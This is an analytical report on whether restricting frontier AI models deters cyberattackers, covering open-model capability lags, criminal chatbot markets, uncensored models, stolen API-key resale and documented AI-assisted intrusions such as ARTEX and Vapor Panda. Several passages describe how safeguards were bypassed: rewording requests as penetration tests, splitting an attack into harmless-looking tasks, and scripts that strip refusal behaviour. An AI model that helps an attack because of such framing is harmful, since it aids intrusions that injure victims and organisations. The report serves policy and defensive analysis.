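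Epoch AI and AISI count the lag differently, which makes Epoch AI's figure look worse for open models than AISI's four months. AISI counted from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. By that method GLM-5.3, released in August, was four or five months behind the March and April models it roughly matched. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was two months old and still the best open model. Someone who relies on open models therefore falls further behind each month until a better one comes out, and then catches up suddenly.

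Closed models have meanwhile improved. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's index in October. By July, the best closed models were completing The Last Ones in most runs, so the test no longer separated them well, and AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models had broken through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on it. GLM-5.3 would probably fail, since it scores slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index and even GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

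All these comparisons may overstate what a misuse actor gives up, because the institutes switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. A customer whose request is blocked gets no help with it, however capable the model is. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers also got help writing exploits from unaltered versions of K3 and GLM-5.2. An attacker whom a frontier provider reliably blocks therefore gains capability by switching to an open model. Attackers lose capability by switching only if the frontier model would have helped them, because its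 safeguards failed or somebody had switched them off.

### Why a gap in months does not measure harm

An actor who switches from a closed model to an open one loses the difference between the two models' chances of completing the actor's task. Every task has a threshold of ability below which a model is useless for it. If the open model is above the threshold, the actor loses nothing by switching. If only the closed model is above it, the actor can no longer use a model to complete the task. If neither model is above it, the actor loses nothing, because the closed model would have failed too.

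Current open models can easily write fraud messages, since in 2024 the NCSC already thought public models were good enough for simple phishing. A better model might write a slightly more persuasive message, but a fraudster also needs a list of victims and a way to collect the money, and no model provides those.

Exploiting a known flaw in a web browser is harder, and open models seem to have become able to do it during the summer of 2026. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser some time before users receive the update. Anyone who studies a fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, without human help and using about $1,000 of computing. A victim only had to load a web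 page, and the attacker could then read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. In July, K3 had not gained full control through any of the 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine. The browsers and the measures of success differ, so the results are not strictly comparable, but two months earlier an attacker who wanted this kind of help would probably have needed a closed model.

GPT-6 Astra can find a new way into a hardened system in Zero Energy, and open models probably can't. Before GPT-6 Astra, the task was beyond both frontier and open models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, was also beyond both in the spring. Digital Watch reported that no model had completed it when AISI tested GPT-5.5. Restricting a frontier model does not prevent an attack the model can't carry out, but the restriction may matter a great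 deal once the next model can.

An average lag of six months is therefore a poor measure of how much crime the restrictions prevent. For tasks between the two levels, it roughly indicates how long the protection will last. Defenders can use this time to raise the threshold. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

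### Unreliable models and repeated attempts

The thresholds are less sharp than this account suggests, because a model may succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten runs. If every attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten would need only two attempts to reach about the same chance (1 − 0.3² = 0.91).

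A lone professional hacker with a $10,000 budget could afford the extra attempts. If nearly all of the 100 million tokens in a run are input, Moonshot would charge $30 to $300 per run, depending on how much of the text is repeated, so twenty-two runs would cost about $660 to $6,600. However, the true success rate is uncertain, because one success in ten test runs is compatible with a rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

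Repeated attempts also work better in a simulation than in a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or end the attacker's access. This matters most to an attacker who must break into one particular organization. A criminal who will take any victim can try a hundred similar companies once each and, with a one-in-ten success rate, would still break into about ten. An unreliable model may therefore be good enough for indiscriminate crime long before it is good enough for attacking a chosen target.

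### What each kind of actor loses

Low-skill opportunists lose no capability when they switch to open models for fraud or other simple work. In a longer operation, they depend on the model for every step, and Irregular found that open models are weakest at staying reliable over many steps.

A novice can still do considerable harm with a model that is no longer at the frontier. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren believes the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own hardware. He did not test this, but GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated network, so the claim is plausible at least for the larger open models, which most novices would have to use through a host.

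Whether an open model helps a novice also depends on how the novice words the request. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused when CAISI gave it exploits to develop without stating one. Even an open model may therefore refuse a novice who states a criminal plan, until the novice learns to describe the work as a security test or finds a copy without safeguards.

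Experts can make up for much of what a weaker model lacks. Uren cites the security researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl, who use open models less capable than the frontier ones to find flaws. This fits Irregular's results on real systems, where K3 and GLM-5.2 did useful research but did not turn it into a proven attack. A researcher can choose which leads to follow and finish the exploit by hand. These examples show that experts find open models useful, but they don't show how many more flaws the same people would find with a frontier model. Switching may slow experts down considerably even if they can still do the work.

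An organized criminal group can hire specialists and use the model only for the tasks it does well. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which stands to gain more from a private AI system that helps with many tasks. He expects people to supervise teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them, and he thinks GLM-5.2 was already good enough for this in June. If he is right, a group that attacks poorly defended companies loses little by switching except some staff time. A group that wants to rob a well-defended bank loses more, because its specialists may miss a way in that only the newest closed models can find. Actors can also combine weak and strong models, so they need not switch completely.

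State-backed actors are the most likely to want capabilities that only the newest models have, because they often attack hardened targets. But the provider of a frontier service can see from their requests which systems they are attacking and how, and it can ban them, warn the victims or inform its own government. For a valuable target, a state may therefore run an open model privately and accept slower progress and more work for its staff. It already employs people who can find new flaws, so they may still be able to complete tasks that the open model can't.

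States can also wait for open models to improve. RAND describes a leading state-sponsored operation as having a year, longer than the four to seven months by which open models trailed in AISI's tests. If open models keep improving at the recent pace, a team that starts with an inadequate model may have an adequate one before the operation ends, unless the target has become harder to attack.

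## What criminals buy, share and steal

An offender who cannot install a model, or cannot afford the hardware for a good one, can pay someone else for access. Criminals have sold this access since 2023, at first through chatbots supposedly built for crime and more recently through cheap access to mainstream chatbots. Studies of this trade by several research teams are the best evidence of what ordinary offenders do when a provider refuses them, though each team saw only the part of the market that it could search, buy from or lure into a trap.

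### Chatbots sold for crime

Lin, Liao and colleagues (*Malla*, 2024) studied the market's beginnings. They searched nine underground markets and forums for words related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these advertised a malicious AI service, and they covered 14 services. The team also found 198 free chatbots with malicious purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish customized chatbots.

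The team obtained nine of the 14 services and identified the model behind seven of them from code, network traffic or the style of the answers. Six ran on models from OpenAI. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used an altered version of Meta's open model Llama 2. The other two products were sets of instructions for getting past a chatbot's refusals. Of the 198 free chatbots, only two used an open model. So in 2023, products sold as alternatives to the mainstream chatbots usually ran on the same companies' models.

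| Service | Price | Model behind it | Replies to malware requests with code that compiled | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | Website gone |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
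| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | Website gone |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Altered Llama 2 | 21% | Working |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Working |

More expensive services were not reliably better, and even the better ones were weak. The team asked for code to attack two known flaws and got 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. When 83 people judged a mix of emails, they recognized 78 percent of the services' phishing messages and 69 percent of older phishing messages written without AI. The emails had no sender addresses, so this test compared only the wording.

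The team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Other customers made similar complaints about WormGPT, whose two cryptocurrency addresses still took in $28,325 in about two months.

Sellers now have much better open models to work with, such as GLM-5.3, but some still pass off commercial models as their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, advertised as a custom, privately hosted model for hacking. Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Google's own Gemini.

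Buyers of such products are still using a restricted service, so advertisements for criminal models are weak evidence of how many offenders have switched to open models.

### Altered models and who downloads them

Open models without safeguards are free to download. The most detailed study of them is *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, which has the same lead author as *Malla*. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so testing them all one at a time would have taken more than 13 years. The team instead searched the site for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, and found the 17,104 models it studied.

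The team used the models' descriptions to build a family tree showing which model each one came from and what data it was trained on. They labelled 2,436 models as having or lacking safeguards, then trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions and their relatives in the tree. For example, a model made by training an unsafe parent on toxic text is probably unsafe too, even if this is not in its description.

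The network's classifications matched the labels about 99 percent of the time on models not used to train it. The labels relied on developers' descriptions, so the team also put harmful questions to the random sample of 84 altered models. These answered without refusing 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for another 22 models that the network had classified as having safeguards. Altered models are therefore much more compliant, though many still refuse some requests.

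Of the 11,598 models without safeguards, 8,647 are compressed copies of other models, which leaves only about 3,000 distinct ones. A few toolmakers did much of the skilled work. Developers made 548 of the models by finding and disabling the part that produces refusals, and the 180 who named the script they used listed only six different scripts.

The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. The ten most popular account for nearly half of that total. Most of those ten are general-purpose models, like Mistral-7B, with many legitimate users, and one user may download a model many times.

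The team looked for links to crime in three places:

- On the web, they confirmed that 52 AI applications ran on these models. Sexual role play was the most common service, offered by 37 of them, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.
- On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they found 229 applications. Most were harmless, and the 14 they classed as malicious were all for sexual role play or stories.
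- On three underground forums, they collected 16,106 listings and found 32 that mentioned any of the models. Twenty of these promoted applications, and the other twelve explained how to run a model at home.

Much of the role play is probably legal, though the team found that some of it involved child sexual abuse. There is little evidence of use in hacking compared with the enormous supply. But the 32 listings are a minimum, because a criminal who runs a downloaded model privately has no reason to mention it on a public forum.

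### What forum members use

The largest study of ordinary offenders comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on 97,895 discussions from this collection that touched on AI between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Software sorted the discussions by topic. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others. The team later extended the collection to July 10, 2026 and analysed another 575 discussions.

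Most forum members who use AI still use mainstream chatbots. They mainly ask for help with ordinary programming, such as fixing errors or writing short scripts, which providers have no reason to refuse. The forums already offer ready-made tools for specifically criminal tasks, and beginners find these more useful than code they have to coax out of a chatbot. Refusals therefore affect fewer offenders than one might expect.

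Chatbots sold for crime attracted a lot of curiosity but satisfied few customers. People mainly asked for free access, speculated about the future or complained that the code did not work without expert help. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted in 2024 that it was just GPT-J 6B, a small open model, and that getting round ChatGPT's refusals worked as well or better. Interest in these products has declined since early 2024. An earlier study of 160 forum discussions, which Hughes and colleagues cite, also found that members mostly tried to adapt mainstream tools and rarely succeeded with custom ones.

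Some members tried to replace restricted services with open models. Ways of getting past the mainstream chatbots' refusals became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week. Members began to share methods that work on downloaded models instead, because these keep working. They found these models slower, much less capable and too demanding for their hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder novices even when people can get round them, because the extra effort makes large-scale crime harder.

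Mainstream services became even more popular in 2026. From January, many forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for general coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and others finished software but failed to make money from it.

This is good evidence about people who talk on open forums, but it reveals little about organized groups, which use private channels. Successful offenders may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that someone would normally sell tools or guides based on a real advance, and they found no serious hacking tools for sale with a built-in language model. That argument is reasonable for mass-market tools but weaker for a gang that profits by keeping its methods to itself.

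The collection ends three or four weeks after GLM-5.2 came out and before the release of GLM-5.3, so most complaints about open models concern much weaker ones. It also ends before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September. Offenders who gave up on open models in 2025 may get better results if they try again.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can buy stolen access to frontier models. Companies that build AI into their software usually pay by the token and identify themselves to the provider with a key, a kind of password that their programs send with each request. Anyone with the key can use the model at the company's expense. The security company Sysdig calls this unauthorized use LLMjacking.

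Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Google's security company Mandiant. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that total charges at some companies reached $1 million before they cut off the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes another case in which intruders made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or about 17 per second, far more than one person could type.

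The thieves often leave the selling to others. Google found that different people run the gateways that sell access, which it calls "LLM Mixers". A gateway pools many stolen keys and passes its customers' requests through them. One such service, which left a single victim with almost $1 million in charges, could sell unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month because it wasn't paying for them.

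Outsiders cannot always tell whether a cheap service depends on theft. One service, which *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) identifies as Jet Night, offers an unlimited plan for about $60. The paper notes that Google only believes the service runs on stolen keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller that claims to get its tokens from the free credits AI companies give to startups. Another reseller, Poison Claude, passed its customers' prompts to Anthropic and returned the answers. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

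In *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, 龙 reports on a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. Google's researchers had found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, which would reduce the price of a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a replacement if the provider bans the first account.

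Hultquist also said that criminal and state-backed groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own AI models there. The earlier cost comparison left out this way of using an open model. An intruder who takes over a server powerful enough for Kimi K3 can run the model there for free until the owner notices. Hultquist said newly installed AI systems are a good hiding place because the owner expects a sudden rise in computing use.

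Researchers can also observe the trade by setting traps. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how a researcher left decoy Amazon cloud credentials on the internet. One operator took 53 of them in six days and tried them within about ten seconds on the cheapest AI model that Amazon sells, probably to check whether they worked.

Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports a bigger experiment by the company Pillar Security, whose decoy AI systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar linked three parties in a chain from searching for exposed systems to selling access. The session count overstates the size of that business because Pillar attributes the sessions to several attackers, including a separate campaign that was only exploring. Decoys of this kind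 record attempts and provide no information about the eventual buyers.

Keys for AI services are a small part of the trade in stolen credentials. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that these keys make up about 5 percent of the secrets that password-stealing malware collects, and that most of them are for OpenAI. Amazon cloud credentials make up 46 percent. These can also give access to AI models, since Google found intruders switching on AI services that the victim had never used.

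Amazon found that attackers were using stolen keys to run AI models that searched for more keys. Earlier victims therefore paid for running the models, an expense that might otherwise discourage a small group from a long search.

This demand does not prove that criminals prefer frontier models to open ones. Hughes and colleagues found that many forum members wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits, and some of Poison Claude's 900 customers may simply have wanted a discount. But the prices still matter to an opportunist with $1,000 who is choosing between the two, because one long job on a legitimately hosted copy of K3 costs about $45, while $60 buys a month of stolen access to a stronger model.

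Resale also makes a provider's identity checks much less effective, because the provider has verified the victim, not the buyer. If the provider cancels the key, the victim loses access, but the buyer may only have to wait for the seller to supply another.

### One supplier, many buyers

One skilled person can alter a model, host it or run a gateway for hundreds of customers. Each customer needs only an account and a way to pay, so their own hardware hardly matters. Cybercrime already worked this way before AI. Hughes and colleagues explain that buyers struggled with complicated hacking tools, so sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service.

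An open model suits such a seller because no developer can switch it off. At $60 a month each, 35 subscribers would cover the hardware rent for a 120-billion-parameter model, even at the highest price in the earlier comparison. Covering K3's rent of $62,500 a month would take more than 1,000 subscribers, and one server might be too slow for them all. A reseller of stolen frontier access has almost none of these costs. Theft may therefore be holding back the market for privately hosted open models, which could grow if companies learned to protect their keys.

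Buyers need less skill when the seller supplies a finished product rather than a model. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a person the buyer chose, which required no skill from the buyer. Hughes and colleagues see this trade as a sign that safeguards were working, since nobody would pay for something that every image generator did for free. They are probably right that the safeguards kept customers from making the pictures themselves, but customers could get around them by paying a seller $1.

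A person who rents a chatbot for hacking still has to decide what to ask for, notice mistakes and carry out the attack. Beginners on the forums got stuck on these tasks even with Claude. Models that work more independently need less direction, and the novice described by Uren managed with vague instructions. As models improve, renting one becomes more like paying someone else to carry out the whole crime.

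Dishonest sellers make the market less useful to newcomers, who need it most. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen a marked increase in scams that offer fake access to Claude. Unlike experienced criminals, newcomers lack the knowledge to test a service and trusted contacts to ask about it, and they can hardly complain to the police. Buyers also have to trust the seller with every prompt, so an organized group planning a valuable attack has good reason to employ its own specialist instead.

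Suppliers are also vulnerable to outside pressure. Three of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained for *Malla* stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, though OpenAI apparently didn't intend this. WormGPT's operators announced its closure after press attention. One vendor had posted 11 of the 25 listings in the study, so removing a few people might have disrupted much of the early market.

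Pressure has been less effective against free products. The *Malla* team reported the 198 malicious chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, and 150 were still available in March 2024. Altered open models are even harder to remove, because a third of those in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other sites.

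## Which models attackers have used in practice

Members of criminal forums are mostly small offenders. Investigations of break-ins also cover the state-backed groups and professional gangs that have no reason to post there, and sometimes identify the model an attacker used. By 2025, state-backed hackers were using both open and closed models.

### Early cases on open and closed models

In June 2025 Google identified malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, used by APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government. The program posed as an image generator. While the victim typed descriptions of pictures, it sent its own requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which wrote commands for finding and copying the victim's documents. The requests went through Hugging Face, which stores models and also runs them for customers. Most malware contains its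 commands from the start, so security software can learn to recognize them, but PROMPTSTEAL requested its commands while running. Google had not seen malware do this before and considered the technique immature.

A Russian intelligence service can afford to run this model itself, since its 32 billion parameters fit on one large gaming graphics card. It probably used a hosting service instead because malware on a stranger's computer has to reach its model over the internet, and a connection to a popular website looks less suspicious than one to an unknown server. Other attackers built similar programs around closed models. HONESTCUE, another family of malware that Google found, used Google's Gemini to write code for downloading further malware.

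The second state-backed case involved a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations worldwide and had broken into a small number of them. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The operators got Claude to cooperate by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing defences. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and notified the victims.

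This group could presumably have paid to run any open model available at the time. In AISI's tests, the open models of that period were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones at hacking, so the group may have found them too unreliable for a long operation. It may also have had little reason to switch while its cover story was working on Claude. But using Claude allowed Anthropic to study the whole operation and publish an account of it.

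The unskilled hacker described by Uren, who broke into at least 14 companies, also used closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Restrictions should stop novices most easily, because they have no specialist to rephrase refused requests and no server to run an alternative model. Yet this one got enough help from two restricted services by giving vague instructions. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a provider's rules deter novices only when the provider enforces them well.

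### How ARTEX works and how it spread

In autumn 2026 much of the attention moved to ARTEX, an agentic attack framework that works with almost any model. A Chinese security engineer published it free on GitHub for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August.

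A user of the ARTEX framework describes a goal in ordinary language. Some of its AI agents plan the work while others run commands and read the results, and they coordinate as they go. ARTEX contains no language model, so the user has to connect one. The FBI lists Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. A user who loses access to one model can therefore connect another. ARTEX also improves whenever a better model comes out.

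The agents are particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. They produce a lot of suspicious traffic, which may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to respond. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then it had between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub stars, and many people had copies. It has kept spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers using one modified version, AntiFox, to look for Amazon cloud credentials. Separate frameworks, including Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike, have a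 similar design, so attackers would have had alternatives even if ARTEX had been completely removed.

ARTEX's control panel is open to the internet by default, so outsiders can count some installations. Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with an exposed copy. The FBI reports more than 1,600 for early November and thinks the true total is much higher, since many copies sit behind firewalls. These are counts of installations, some of which probably belong to security testers and researchers, and one attacker can run several.

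### Vapor Panda's campaign

The best-documented state-backed user is a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and has followed since 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which the group used ARTEX, DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The campaign began on October 17, nine days after the developer withdrew ARTEX.

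Within 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, the offices of a European president and prime minister, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organizations in fields such as defence, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

Reports of the group's success differ widely. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the number of compromised targets at about 140. CrowdStrike had told him that about 70 percent of the targets were compromised, some confirmed and others judged so with moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after the initial break-in at only nine. Breaking into 140 organizations is serious, but it does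 not mean the group stole secrets from all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the most extensive intrusions were at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. It adds that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage it drew on cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

The human operators still contributed a lot. They told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and find out which computers had security software. In one intrusion, they supplied authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. The agent used these to forge an administrator's pass and read mailboxes, then tried to get further into the network with a key that apparently came from a 2024 email leak. A novice with the same tool and model would not have had these keys or known how to use them.

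AI mainly let a small team do more work. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while the company saw ARTEX exceed 1,500. He saw nothing new in the methods.

The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus, so 1.4 billion would cost roughly $17 or $1,190. If all 200 targets had needed as much planning, the total would have been about $3,300 with DeepSeek and $238,000 with Opus. A leading state-backed group could pay either amount from the $10 million budget RAND assumes for it, but a lone professional with $10,000 could pay only the DeepSeek bill. These estimates assume that Vapor Panda reused as much text between requests as AISI's test runs did, and they leave out the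 agents that carried out the work, so the true costs could be considerably higher.

Storm-0940, another group that works for the Chinese state, has also used ARTEX. Microsoft attributed an attack on the software company ConnectWise to this group. The attackers compromised the company's cloud backup service, which gave them access to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream customers. The security company Deepwatch describes another suspected Chinese state operation, which used what Deepwatch calls a "split-model" AI setup against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Like Vapor Panda, these operators apparently preferred to combine models rather than rely on one.

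### Criminal attacks, including the South Korean banks

The most damaging criminal attacks linked to ARTEX hit banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. The FBI calls them financially motivated and says the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike did not link them to any group it knew. According to Greig, these attacks and similar ones in Japan became national scandals.

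The attackers could be an experienced gang, a lone professional or a group of beginners, and the value of restrictions depends on which they are. A break-in at a bank does not prove that the intruders were experts who could defeat its main defences, because ARTEX looks for the weakest system connected to an organization.

Many of the other campaigns look opportunistic. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, link one campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen keys, public sign-up pages and unprotected storage at many organizations in parallel, and sent almost every request from a different internet address. Stolen credentials worked at one organization, where the agents copied private code, found more credentials in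 it and eventually gained full control of a cluster of servers.

Wiz was tracking about a dozen such campaigns and warned against treating them as the work of one group. ARTEX was not the first framework to produce this kind of result. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported in September that a financially motivated attacker had used cooperating agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

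Amazon's investigators saw ARTEX in the operation that used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys. They also found a second campaign that used faked live video to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) reports that these attempts failed, and that Amazon had only moderate confidence in a link to Chinese groups. The failed attempts show that some identity checks still work against attackers who use AI.

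### Which models ran ARTEX, and where

The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. It says these models were common because they were capable enough, cost relatively little, and showed no guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing.

This is the most direct evidence that attackers are using open models for serious intrusions, but it is limited. The FBI cites two analyses, one of which it also cites for the South Korean attacks, and gives no count of installations or percentage for each model. The finding also covers only ARTEX, and attackers who use Claude or GPT may be missing from it because they prefer the agent software that Anthropic and OpenAI supply.

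The FBI does not say whether the attackers ran the DeepSeek models themselves or paid a company to run them. The accounts of Vapor Panda do not settle this either. There are several hints that hosted access was common:

- The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to external model providers.
- CrowdStrike calls the second model in Vapor Panda's campaign "another commercial LLM", which suggests that it regarded DeepSeek as a commercial service too.
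- Amazon's key thieves were paying for their models with stolen credentials, and nobody needs those to run a private copy.

None of this rules out self-hosting. One hobbyist ran a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on old servers, and a state-backed group could easily run it uncompressed. An investigator who sees only the attacks on a victim's network usually cannot tell where the model is running.

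If most of these attackers used DeepSeek's own service, they did not need the published weights. A closed model that was equally cheap and did not refuse them would have worked as well. The published weights would matter if DeepSeek started to monitor and ban such customers, because they could then move to another host or run a private copy. Customers banned by Anthropic cannot do this with Claude.

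Geography may also partly explain why attackers prefer Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. ARTEX's developer is Chinese, and so are many of the attackers that investigators have identified. A Chinese hacker who picks DeepSeek may be choosing the local product, as most Chinese programmers do, and may never have received a refusal from an American model.

### The cases compared

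| Attack | Actor | Model | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL malware, 2025 | State-backed (Russia) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, open | Hosted on Hugging Face | Generated commands for stealing documents |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | State-backed (China) | Claude, closed | Anthropic's own service, until it banned the accounts | About 30 targets, a small number breached |
| Lone hacker | Low-skill opportunist | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed | Frontier services | At least 14 companies breached |
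| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | State-backed (China) | DeepSeek, open, and an unidentified commercial model | Unclear for DeepSeek; subscription for the other | Over 200 targets; about 140 judged compromised, with later activity confirmed at nine |
| ConnectWise, autumn 2026 | State-backed (China) | Unidentified, through ARTEX | Unclear | Access to more than 2,250 customers' systems |
| South Korean financial institutions, autumn 2026 | Financially motivated, unidentified | Possibly DeepSeek, through ARTEX | Unclear | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
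| Theft of AI keys, autumn 2026 | Several groups, possibly Chinese | Various, through ARTEX | Stolen access | More stolen keys, which paid for further searches |

In the table, state-backed groups used both open and closed models, and the one clear novice used closed models. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if restrictions simply led capable attackers to switch to open models and the rest to give up. But seven cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and investigators selected them because they were unusual.

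When an attack took place may explain the choice of model better than who carried it out. The attackers who relied on Claude and GPT did so before the open models of mid-2026 came out. Attackers in autumn 2026 had DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and a free framework to run them in. PROMPTSTEAL also fits this explanation, because it needed only a few short commands, which a small open model could already write in 2025.

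### The NCSC's forecast and what happened

In November 2026, the NCSC reported findings that agree with the American ones on the main points. It named both cheap open models and illegal resellers, without saying which was more common, and did not find attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness.

In January 2024, the agency forecast that AI would give attackers minimal help with the later stages of an attack over the next two years. The forecast underestimated that help. In the espionage campaign that used Claude, which fell within those two years, Anthropic reported that Claude moved through networks largely by itself. ARTEX appeared some months after the period ended, so it isn't evidence for or against the forecast.

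Attackers have since used AI in those stages more often. Anthropic studied people who had misused its models for hacking, and the share whose activity it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second, less than a year later. Most of the increase came from activities such as moving between computers and extracting passwords. Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need top-level skills to carry out every stage of an intrusion.

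These gains have limits. In some of the ARTEX attacks behind the FBI's notice, ordinary security software blocked the agents when they tried to reach the computers that manage all of a network's accounts.

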